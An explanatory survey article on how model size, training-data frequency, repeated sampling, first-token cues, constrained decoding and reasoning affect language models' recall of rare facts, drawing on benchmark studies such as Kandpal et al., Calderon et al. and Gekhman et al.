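In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) showed that recall depends strongly on repetition. They searched the training data of several open models for documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Size also helped, as this model was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version on questions with more than 100,000 such documents.

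The document counts are rough. In a sample of 300 matching documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. But repetition probably does cause the higher accuracy. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents that matched a selection of questions. Accuracy on those questions dropped, especially where many documents had been removed. Questions about rare facts are also not simply harder, because people who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did better on them than on other questions.

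Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated BLOOM's trend on rare facts and concluded that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about them well. At two bits per parameter, such a model could store 100 trillion facts of 20 bits each. The extrapolation is therefore better evidence of how slowly models of that period learned rare facts than of how much space those facts need.

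### Size and frequency together

Smith, Shock and colleagues (*Predictable Confabulations*, 2026) combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy and health, with more than 8 million works each, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against databases, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. Multiplying the two results gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

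The main analysis used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral series. All were dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The scores followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

quality = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. The formula gives these scores for three model sizes.

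| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Having ten times as many works on a topic raises the score about as much as doubling the model's size. The 8-billion-parameter model scores lower on a topic with a million works than the largest model does on a topic with a hundred.

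Larger models recall the same famous papers as smaller ones, plus some less famous ones. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in scores, with size accounting for 42 percentage points and frequency for 18. Smith and colleagues report that the share rises to between 74% and 94% within a single model series. Those higher figures appear to describe how the average scores of only three to six models rise with size, and so few averages are easier to fit than 384 separate combinations of model and topic. It is fairer to compare them with the 79% that size alone explains in the average scores of all 16 models.

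Much of the remaining difference between models is due to training. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, six times the score of Qwen3 at the same size and higher than Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by treating each concept in a model as a direction in N-dimensional space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Retrieving one concept therefore also retrieves a little of many others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so quadrupling N halves the interference. If frequent mentions in training strengthen a concept's signal, common concepts will be retrievable in smaller models and rarer ones only in larger models.

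Smith and colleagues offer this to motivate the formula, not to prove it. They could not measure N or the strength of any signal, and their data also fit other explanations. For example, a model that filled its storage with the most common facts first would also recall rarer papers as it grew. The two explanations have different consequences for repeated sampling, which might sometimes recover a fact whose signal is just below the noise but would not recover one the model never stored.

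The study is observational, since nobody varied the frequency of a topic while keeping the model the same. It uses OpenAlex counts as a proxy for training data that the researchers could not see. A topic with more works has more distinct papers to recall as well as more mentions of each one. All the references were in English, and the study tested each model with only one form of the request, at temperature zero.

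Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, so the other four researchers compared its ratings with those of human reviewers. The ratings matched 94% of the time, and the service never accepted a reference that the reviewers considered fabricated.

Extending the curve suggests that adding parameters is an inefficient way to cover the rarest facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model tested, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues calculate that raising the school dropout score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. The published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion, and both figures are far outside the range of the data.

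### How many bits can samples make up for?

The benefit of repeated sampling can also be measured in bits. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, it is missing log₂(1/p) bits. Finding that answer takes about 1/p samples, so doubling the number of samples makes up for one more missing bit. A hundred samples make up for 6.6 bits and a thousand for 10.

Suppose a large model has stored every fact in a set completely, at 20 bits each, and a model half its size can store only half as many bits. The small model could store 10 bits of every fact. It would then narrow each answer down to 1,024 equally likely candidates, with a single-attempt accuracy of 0.1% and a coverage of 62% after 1,000 samples. Or it could store half of the facts completely and none of the rest. Single-attempt accuracy would then be 50%, and 1,000 samples would raise coverage by less than 0.1 percentage points.

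Real models seem to do some of both. The preference for highly cited papers suggests that they store common facts well and many rare ones hardly at all. But of the references that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced, 30% passed the check in full, 28% passed in part and 42% failed. Many of the partial passes probably described a real paper with a wrong year, author or journal, which is the kind of error partial storage would produce.

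With the smallest models, more attempts may only produce repetition. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

These gains are in coverage only. Picking the right answer out of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes ten bits, which the answer key supplies.

### Inferring size from obscure facts

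Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate a model's size from the facts it can recall. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, many of them about the founding years of minor institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists. In the revised version, Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each model answered each question once, at temperature zero. Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, or almost 5 points per doubling, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

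Li chose the questions in a way that makes this fit look better than it would on ordinary trivia. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into levels. A question went into the third level, for example, if the third model got it right and the second did not. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, on the view that such questions are usually ambiguous. But some may have tested facts that the smaller model had stored and the larger one had not. Li found that leaving any single model out of the calibration hardly changed the fit, but this check doesn't remove the effect of this selection, because the questions stay the same.

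The estimates for commercial models have proved sensitive to errors in the scoring code and the questions. The first version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside readers re-ran the code and found that it replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the method described in the paper. This inflated the scores of small models that guessed a lot. The readers also judged 131 of the questions to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion.

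Li's revised version no longer subtracts points for wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. It estimates 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A range that wide is of little use for estimating any one model's size, but accuracy still rises with size among open models after the corrections.

### Total and active parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. They contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The total number determines how much memory the model needs, and the number used per token largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

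A mixture-of-experts model's stored knowledge depends mainly on its total number of parameters. Among the 41 such models in Li's sample, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and active parameters explained 41%. The difference may be smaller than these figures suggest, because most of the active counts in the first version's sample lay between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range makes any factor look less important. The outside readers noted that predictions of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

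A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts per layer that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. If only active parameters stored facts, storage per parameter should have fallen about elevenfold. It fell by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 exposures per fact and 1.5 with 100.

DeepSeek V3 scored 0.75 on scholarly references in Smith and colleagues' test. The dense Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 0.64, and the dense Qwen3 with 32 billion scored 0.29, though it takes about as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek V3. But a large total doesn't guarantee a high score, since GPT-OSS, with 120 billion parameters of which 5 billion are active, scored only 0.14. Anyone comparing a "small" and a "large" model therefore has to state whether they are counting total or active parameters, because a model can have many parameters and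 still do little arithmetic per token.

### Do newer models store more per parameter?

Small models have improved quickly on many benchmarks. According to the proposed Densing Law, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. If that held for factual recall, small models would soon recall as much as the large models of a few years ago.

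Li tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy on obscure facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33. The Densing Law predicts a rise of 1.29 points a month. The outside readers repeated the analysis in several ways and also found no clear improvement over time.

The result does not rule out slow progress. In the middle estimate, being released a year later helps a model as much as being about 27% larger. At the top of the range, it helps as much as being about 85% larger. The Densing Law implies a yearly gain equivalent to making a model almost 11 times as large.

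For models of a fixed size, scores rose by 0.58 points a month on MMLU and 1.99 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, which tests only recall. Just ten models had published SimpleQA scores. A new small model that matches an old large one on MMLU may therefore be well behind it on trivia.

Refusals could hide some improvement, because Li counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer and some newer models give that answer more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions at the fifth level, while its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85% and scored 21.5 points lower overall. Sonnet 4 probably doesn't store that many fewer facts. Refusals could also make some open models in the sample appear to store fewer facts than they do.

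Small models have clearly improved over a longer period. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, released in 2024, did about as well on TriviaQA as the 11-billion-parameter T5 had in 2020, even though T5 had trained on the benchmark's questions. The two tests were set up differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in size. Older models may have trained on most facts too few times to fill their capacity. If longer training on better text has since filled much of that capacity, further gains at the same size would be harder to find, which would fit the flat trend since 2023.

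### A claim that size barely helps

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, argues that performance on knowledge tasks hardly improves beyond 1 to 2 billion parameters. In January 2024, Marín tested two older model series, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed at 19% to 20% at every size, although larger models predicted text better.

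The knowledge test used 250 multiple-choice questions from the mathematics parts of MMLU, including abstract algebra. These questions require calculation and proof more than recall. Every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the results cannot show whether size helps. With 250 questions, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. In another experiment in the paper, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU, apparently on a sample of only about 16 questions.

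Tests of recall give the opposite result, even with models of the same period. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on TriviaQA rose substantially as GPT-Neo models grew from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. Across the 23 newer models in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, size explained 81% of the variation in a combined score from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With each tenfold increase in size, that score rose twice as much as scores for vocabulary, grammar and sentence meaning.

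## Is an answer that never appears missing or out of reach?

When an answer never appears, the fact is usually missing from a small model, but in the largest models it is more often stored but out of reach. In the most thorough test so far, a model with 1 billion parameters failed to reproduce 85% of a set of Wikipedia facts, even when given the surrounding text. The strongest commercial models reproduced 95% to 98% of them. Without reasoning first, however, those models could not reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of the facts.

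What repeated sampling can do depends on whether the model has stored the fact. If a model never stored a birthplace, every sample is a guess, and no number of samples will reliably supply the right town. If the model did store it, a different question, more context, a hint or some reasoning may raise p, the chance that a sample is right. Asking the same question again leaves p unchanged, so sampling alone may never produce the stored fact if p is tiny.

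*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, using 50-token passages from books. It counts a passage as memorised if a model gives it a higher probability than comparable text the model never saw in training. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability required was as low as 10⁻²⁷ for some books. If a passage's probability is just above that, it is evidence that the model stored the passage, but nobody could draw enough samples to see the passage appear.

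Training can also push facts out of reach without erasing them. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that further training on example answers lowered a model's score on open-ended TriviaQA questions from 63.1% to 43.8%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts hardly changed, and the right answer's first token stayed near the top of the model's ranking. Some of the drop may come from correct answers that were worded differently, because the score required an exact match.

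### Testing facts instead of questions

A model that can't name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) may never have stored the fact. Or it may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it from that question, in which case it might still be able to say where Oasis first played. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) by asking ten questions about each of 2,150 facts.

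Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and wrote the questions. It also used Google Search to discard questions with more than one defensible answer. The researchers put all ten questions to 13 models, with and without reasoning, and sampled eight responses each time at temperature 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses, about 4.5 million in total, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

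Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact, meaning stored it in its parameters. One gives the model the source text up to the answer and asks it to continue. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the text names three founding members and stops at "along with bassist", and the answer is Bobby Paterson. The other gives the same text but ends with a direct question. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to at least one of these questions are right. The model must answer without reasoning, so it can't work out the answer from other facts.

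Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact, this time without the source text. Two follow the direction of the text (who was the bassist?) and two reverse it (which band did Bobby Paterson help to form?), with each pair asking the same question in different words. A model counts as knowing a fact if more than half of its responses to each of the four questions are right. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

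The results place each fact in one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

A model that can complete the text about Oasis with "the Boardwalk", but can't name Oasis when asked who first played there, has encoded the fact but can't recall it directly. If the model answers all four questions correctly with reasoning, the fact's profile is "recall with thinking". Otherwise, the profile is "recall failure".

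### Storage and recall by model size

Google's Gemma 3 series shows how the profiles change with model size. The last column of the table is direct recall divided by the share of facts encoded.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Encoded facts directly recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 24% |
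| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 74% |

Encoding failures fall steeply with size, while recall failures stay at around 30% from 4 billion parameters upwards. In the last column, Gemma 3 directly recalls 6% of its encoded facts at 1 billion parameters and 47% at 27 billion, which suggests that size also improves access to stored facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that, in this series, size increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve what it can access. Recall failures stay level because a larger model has more encoded facts that it can fail to recall. The facts that only the larger models encode are probably harder to recall, so the improvement might be greater on a fixed set of facts.

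Reasoning also helps stronger models more. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. When prompted to think step by step, Gemma 3 recovered 21% of the encoded facts it did not recall directly at 27 billion parameters, and 11% at 4 billion.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

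For the strongest models, rare facts are mainly a problem of recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

In the smaller Gemma models, by contrast, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, the gap in recall was not substantially larger than the gap in encoding, so a rare fact was often missing. This fits the earlier evidence that models need many mentions of a fact to learn it. However, page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training data.

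Reversed questions were harder for almost every model. GPT-5 got both forward questions right for 82.9% of its encoded facts, but both reversed questions for only 74%. Earlier research called this difficulty the reversal curse and often attributed it to models storing a fact in only one direction. Wording made no detectable difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

Reversed questions were no longer harder than forward ones when the models were given multiple-choice options. They were easier for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer when the question is reversed.

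Eliminating wrong options may explain part of this result. In the published example, the reversed question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. A model can rule out that option without knowing anything about Paterson. A model guessing blindly would rarely get five of eight responses right, but one that can discard one or two options has a much better chance.

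### Do the definitions exaggerate recall failures?

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. They chose these thresholds because they think one success is enough to show storage, while real knowledge should hold up when the question changes. The stricter test for knowledge also widens the gap between storage and recall. GPT-5 directly recalls 65% of its encoded facts by the four-question test, but 83% if only the forward questions count. For 40% to 50% of the facts the larger models didn't know, they failed only on the reversed questions.

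A model can also fail recall in this study and still give the right answer some of the time. Suppose it answers one of the four questions correctly 40% of the time. It will usually give fewer than five right responses out of eight, so the fact counts as not known. Yet eight samples would include a right answer 98% of the time. Repeated sampling can therefore find the answer for some recall failures, while for others p may be too small. Eight responses can't separate the two groups, since even a p of 5% gives eight wrong responses two times out of three.

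The encoding test has the opposite weakness, because the context may help a model guess. The source texts have a median length of 100 words, and a text about a Glasgow band narrows down where its members were probably born. The researchers tried to select answers that the context does not give away, but did not compare the results with a baseline of facts that the models could not have seen.

Cooper and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of comparable passages written later. Given this baseline, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been prediction.

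*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment, which deleted 50-token sequences that a model could complete and trained a new model without them. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences, or about 1% when a stricter filter also removed partial copies. Near-copies are less of a concern for facts, because a model that learned the bassist's name from another page has still stored it. The bigger concern is that a model can predict a name or a date it hasn't stored, since these are often shorter than ten tokens.

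If large models guess better from context, some of their supposed recall failures are facts they never stored. Running the two encoding tasks on facts newer than the model could test this. But guessing is unlikely to overturn the main result, because a fact counts as encoded only if more than half of the responses are correct. The strongest models' encoding rates also stayed close to their maximum when Calderon and colleagues raised that threshold to 99%.

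The test can also miss stored facts, because a model may fail both context tasks and still have the fact in its parameters. The figures are least certain for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, which gave so many vague or evasive answers that its encoding rate ranges from 14% to 22%, depending on how one treats them. The range for Gemma 3 27B is 76% to 80%.

### Supplying the first token

A smaller hint is to give the model only the beginning of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tested this on 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The models first answered questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions with greedy decoding. The researchers then put the first token of the reference answer at the start of the response and let the model continue. The main results exclude single-token answers because the cue would reveal them completely.

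The cue corrected 22% to 49% of each model's errors. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA and the share of errors corrected across all three sets combined.

| Model | TriviaQA, no cue | TriviaQA, with cue | Errors corrected, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.9% | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.1% | 75.5% | 41.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4% | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0% | 92.2% | 44.6% |
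| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.2% | 68.1% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.3% | 81.6% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0% | 89.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 94.9% | 46.7% |

On TriviaQA, a cue helps a small model about as much as tripling its size. Gemma 3 4B with a cue does slightly better than the 12B version without one, and Llama 3.2 3B with a cue beats Llama 3.1 8B without one. A cue doesn't make up for larger differences in size. Gemma 3 1B with a cue still scores 30 points below the 27B version without one.

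Several controls show that the content of the cue matters. A random token lowered accuracy for every model on every English set, by 23 points on average. In tests on two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, a neutral phrase introducing an answer barely changed accuracy.

Even with these controls, the right token may help by giving away part of the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known the answer. If a cue narrows 1,024 equally likely candidates to 16, it supplies six bits of information and helps as much as drawing 64 times as many samples.

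The researchers therefore paired questions with the same type of answer. For each question, they had the model continue from the first token of the right answer and, separately, from the first token of its partner's answer. They matched the pairs so that the model assigned the two tokens about the same probability. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models changed their answers about as often with the wrong start as with the right one, but continued the right start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the models have some information about the right answer beyond its type, but the preference is too weak to show that they have stored the whole fact in every case.

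The experiment also shows why ordinary sampling misses some of these answers. For 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, a top-p threshold of 0.95 would remove every token that could begin the reference answer. Trying every remaining first token still corrected 25% of these errors, presumably because a right answer can often begin in another way. The cue corrected 40% of them.

Finding the right start without knowing the correct answer was much harder. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 different first characters, at least one of the resulting answers was correct for two thirds of the questions. But the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start, so choosing by confidence helped little.

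### Allowing only valid names

A model may also lose points because it phrases a right answer differently from the reference. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) prevented this by restricting what the model could write. For each question, they listed possible answers, with one fixed name for each. At every step, the decoder permitted only tokens that continued a name on the list, ended the answer or started another one. They did not change the model's parameters.

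They tested models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 19,137 questions from YAGO, a cleaned-up database of facts drawn from Wikidata. Many questions have several right answers, such as the teams Lionel Messi has played for, so the score is an F1 calculated over whole answers instead of words. The short list in the table contains every answer the database records for the question's relation, for example every football team. The long list contains 3.6 million names from all the relations.

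| Model | No restriction | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 12.6 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.9 | 24.3 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 46.0 | 35.8 |

When restricted to the short list, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the unrestricted 70-billion-parameter model. El Hamdani and colleagues take this as a sign that decoding can make up for some of the difference usually attributed to size. But the list also helps the largest model. When all the models use the same short list, the 70-billion-parameter model's lead over the 8-billion-parameter model grows from 11.5 to 13 points, and its lead over the 1-billion-parameter model grows from 24.6 to 33.4.

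The gains don't cleanly measure hidden knowledge, because unrestricted answers had to match the reference exactly. "Marble" was marked wrong where the database has "Tuckahoe marble". On a second set of questions, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models both scored 8.7 without restriction, but 17.6 and 32.0 respectively when restricted to the short list, so exact matching had evidently hidden a large difference between them.

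The short list also gives the models information by ruling out every answer of the wrong kind. With the long list, the larger model gained 3.5 points instead of 13.7 and the smaller one gained 8.3 instead of 12.2, which narrowed the gap between them to 6.7 points. The choice of list therefore affects whether restricting the output helps small or large models more, and the experiment can't show how much of the original gap came from missing knowledge.

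### How much of the gap is missing knowledge?

Errors in small models look more like missing knowledge than errors in large models do, even without help from the experimenter. For wrong answers on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability the model had given to first tokens that could begin the right answer. In Llama models, the share of errors where this probability was at least 20% rose from 16% at 1 billion parameters to 33% at 8 billion and 47% at 70 billion. Qwen models showed the same trend.

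A high probability for the right first token is weak evidence that a model has stored the fact. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with a suitable token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The stricter cases, where the model began with an unsuitable token, still rose from 3% of all errors at 1 billion parameters to 10% at 70 billion.

The first-token cue corrected a similar share of errors in most models, whatever their size. Small models get many easy questions wrong, and on these a hint helps a lot if the model has partial knowledge. The errors that remain in a large model are on harder questions, so the similar shares can have different causes.

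The Gemma 3 results allow a rough estimate of how much storage and recall each contribute to the gap between the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions. A model's direct recall is the share of facts it has encoded multiplied by the share of those it can recall. This is 0.429 × 0.242 = 0.104 for the smaller version and 0.764 × 0.474 = 0.362 for the larger one, a gap of 25.8 percentage points.

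The smaller model would score 18.5% if it encoded as many facts as the larger one but still recalled them at its own rate, and 20.3% if it kept its own facts but recalled them at the larger model's rate. Better storage alone would close about 31% of the gap and better recall alone about 38%, while closing the rest would take both. The storage estimate is probably too high, because the facts a small model lacks tend to be rarer and harder to recall.

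Missing facts limit the smallest model more. Gemma 3 1B has encoded 14.3% of the facts, so even perfect recall would leave it below the 36.2% that the largest version recalls directly. At least 62% of the gap between the two models can't be closed unless the smaller one stores more facts.

By contrast, the 4-billion-parameter model with perfect recall would produce 42.9% of the facts, more than the 27-billion-parameter version recalls directly. But if both had perfect recall, the larger model would produce 76.4%, and the gap between them would widen from 25.8 to 33.5 percentage points.

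## Does longer reasoning recover facts that sampling misses?

Letting a model reason before it answers recovers some facts that repeated sampling misses, but making the reasoning longer usually recovers few more. Reasoning here means the text a model writes before its final answer. Many recent models reason by default, and some let the user turn reasoning off or limit its length. Repeated sampling uses inference compute to generate more answers, while reasoning uses it to generate more text before each answer.

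Reasoning, unlike drawing another sample, can change the chance of a right answer because the model predicts its answer from everything it has written so far. Calderon and colleagues found that models with reasoning on gave the right answer more consistently, so the benefit did not come mainly from more varied answers. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning improved recall by 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

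### Coverage with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models that can answer with or without reasoning: Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since the parameters are the same in both modes, any difference in results must come from how the model uses what it has stored. They drew 100 samples per question in each mode, using questions from SimpleQA Verified and from the four EntityQuestions relations used in *Inside-Out*, whose answers are hard to guess.

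Reasoning raised coverage for every model on both benchmarks, and its lead over direct sampling often widened as the number of samples grew. On SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3's coverage at some sample counts. A gap that remains at 100 samples shows that reasoning made some very unlikely answers much more likely. If reasoning had only helped with answers that were already fairly likely, 100 direct samples would have found them anyway, and the gap would have narrowed. Thousands of direct samples might still have found the very unlikely answers.

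The sampling settings may have exaggerated the result for Qwen3. Gekhman and colleagues followed the developer's recommendations, which set the top-p threshold at 0.95 with reasoning and 0.8 without. The lower threshold may have kept some right answers out of the samples drawn without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes and still improved with reasoning.

The researchers compared models by averaging the relative gain in coverage over all k from 1 to 100, giving more weight to larger values. Weaker models gained more from reasoning by this measure, but a relative gain can be large when the starting point is low. If one model goes from 10% to 20% and another from 50% to 65%, the first doubles its coverage, but the gap between them grows from 40 to 45 percentage points.

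Most of the benefit of reasoning did not come from breaking hard questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified ask for a single fact. The researchers found no evidence that reasoning helped more on the questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning, but there were too few of these to rule out a moderate difference.

### Can reasoning make up for size?

The published results don't show whether Qwen3 with 100 samples matches a single attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Gekhman and colleagues plotted their coverage curves without giving the numerical values. Google has not disclosed the size of either Gemini model, so even a clear answer would provide little evidence about how much additional parameters help.

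The Qwen3 series allows a better comparison, although with only one answer per question in each mode, with and without reasoning. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, recorded how often reasoning changed a right answer on TriviaQA into a wrong one, and the reverse. Adding up their figures gives the accuracy in each mode. The last column is the share of questions for which at least one of the two answers was right.

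| Qwen3 model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Either answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 24.7% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| 4 billion | 39.8% | 46.1% | 51.9% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 56.4% | 63.9% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 65.1% | 71.4% |

For the three smallest models, reasoning helps about as much as making the model 40% to 50% larger. The 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning still does worse than the 14-billion-parameter model without it. The 14-billion-parameter model with reasoning beats the largest model's direct answers, but only because those are barely better than the 14-billion-parameter model's direct answers. When both models reason, the larger one does better at every step in the table.

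The 8-billion-parameter model's two answers together cover more questions than the largest model's direct answer gets right. As with other coverage figures, picking the right answer of the two requires the answer key. Reasoning corrected the smaller model's direct answer on 11.7% of questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7.5%, a net gain of only 4.2 points. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning often contained phrases such as "But wait" in the cases where it introduced an error. Two answers in the same mode may also differ, so reasoning may not have caused every reversal.

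### Filler text

Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test two explanations for the benefit. One is that reasoning gives the model more computation. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more steps in which to find a fact, even if the tokens mean nothing.

To test this, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model then answered as usual. The table shows its single-attempt accuracy and the results of a later experiment that kept only some of the reasoning samples.

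| What came before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler of the same length as the reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning that recalled facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only reasoning whose recalled facts were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The filler's length must have contributed to the improvement, because longer filler did consistently better than the same sentence used just once in the same reasoning mode. The researchers made this comparison because the filler might have helped only by putting the model into that mode, which its training may have favoured.

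On SimpleQA Verified, coverage improved as filler increased to about 2,000 tokens, then declined at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000.

On a single attempt, filler seems to provide most of the benefit of reasoning. This comparison is approximate because the last three rows leave out 25 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions. With many samples, filler of any length performed much worse than real reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter most for answers that the model rarely finds in a single attempt.

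### Related facts

The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra.

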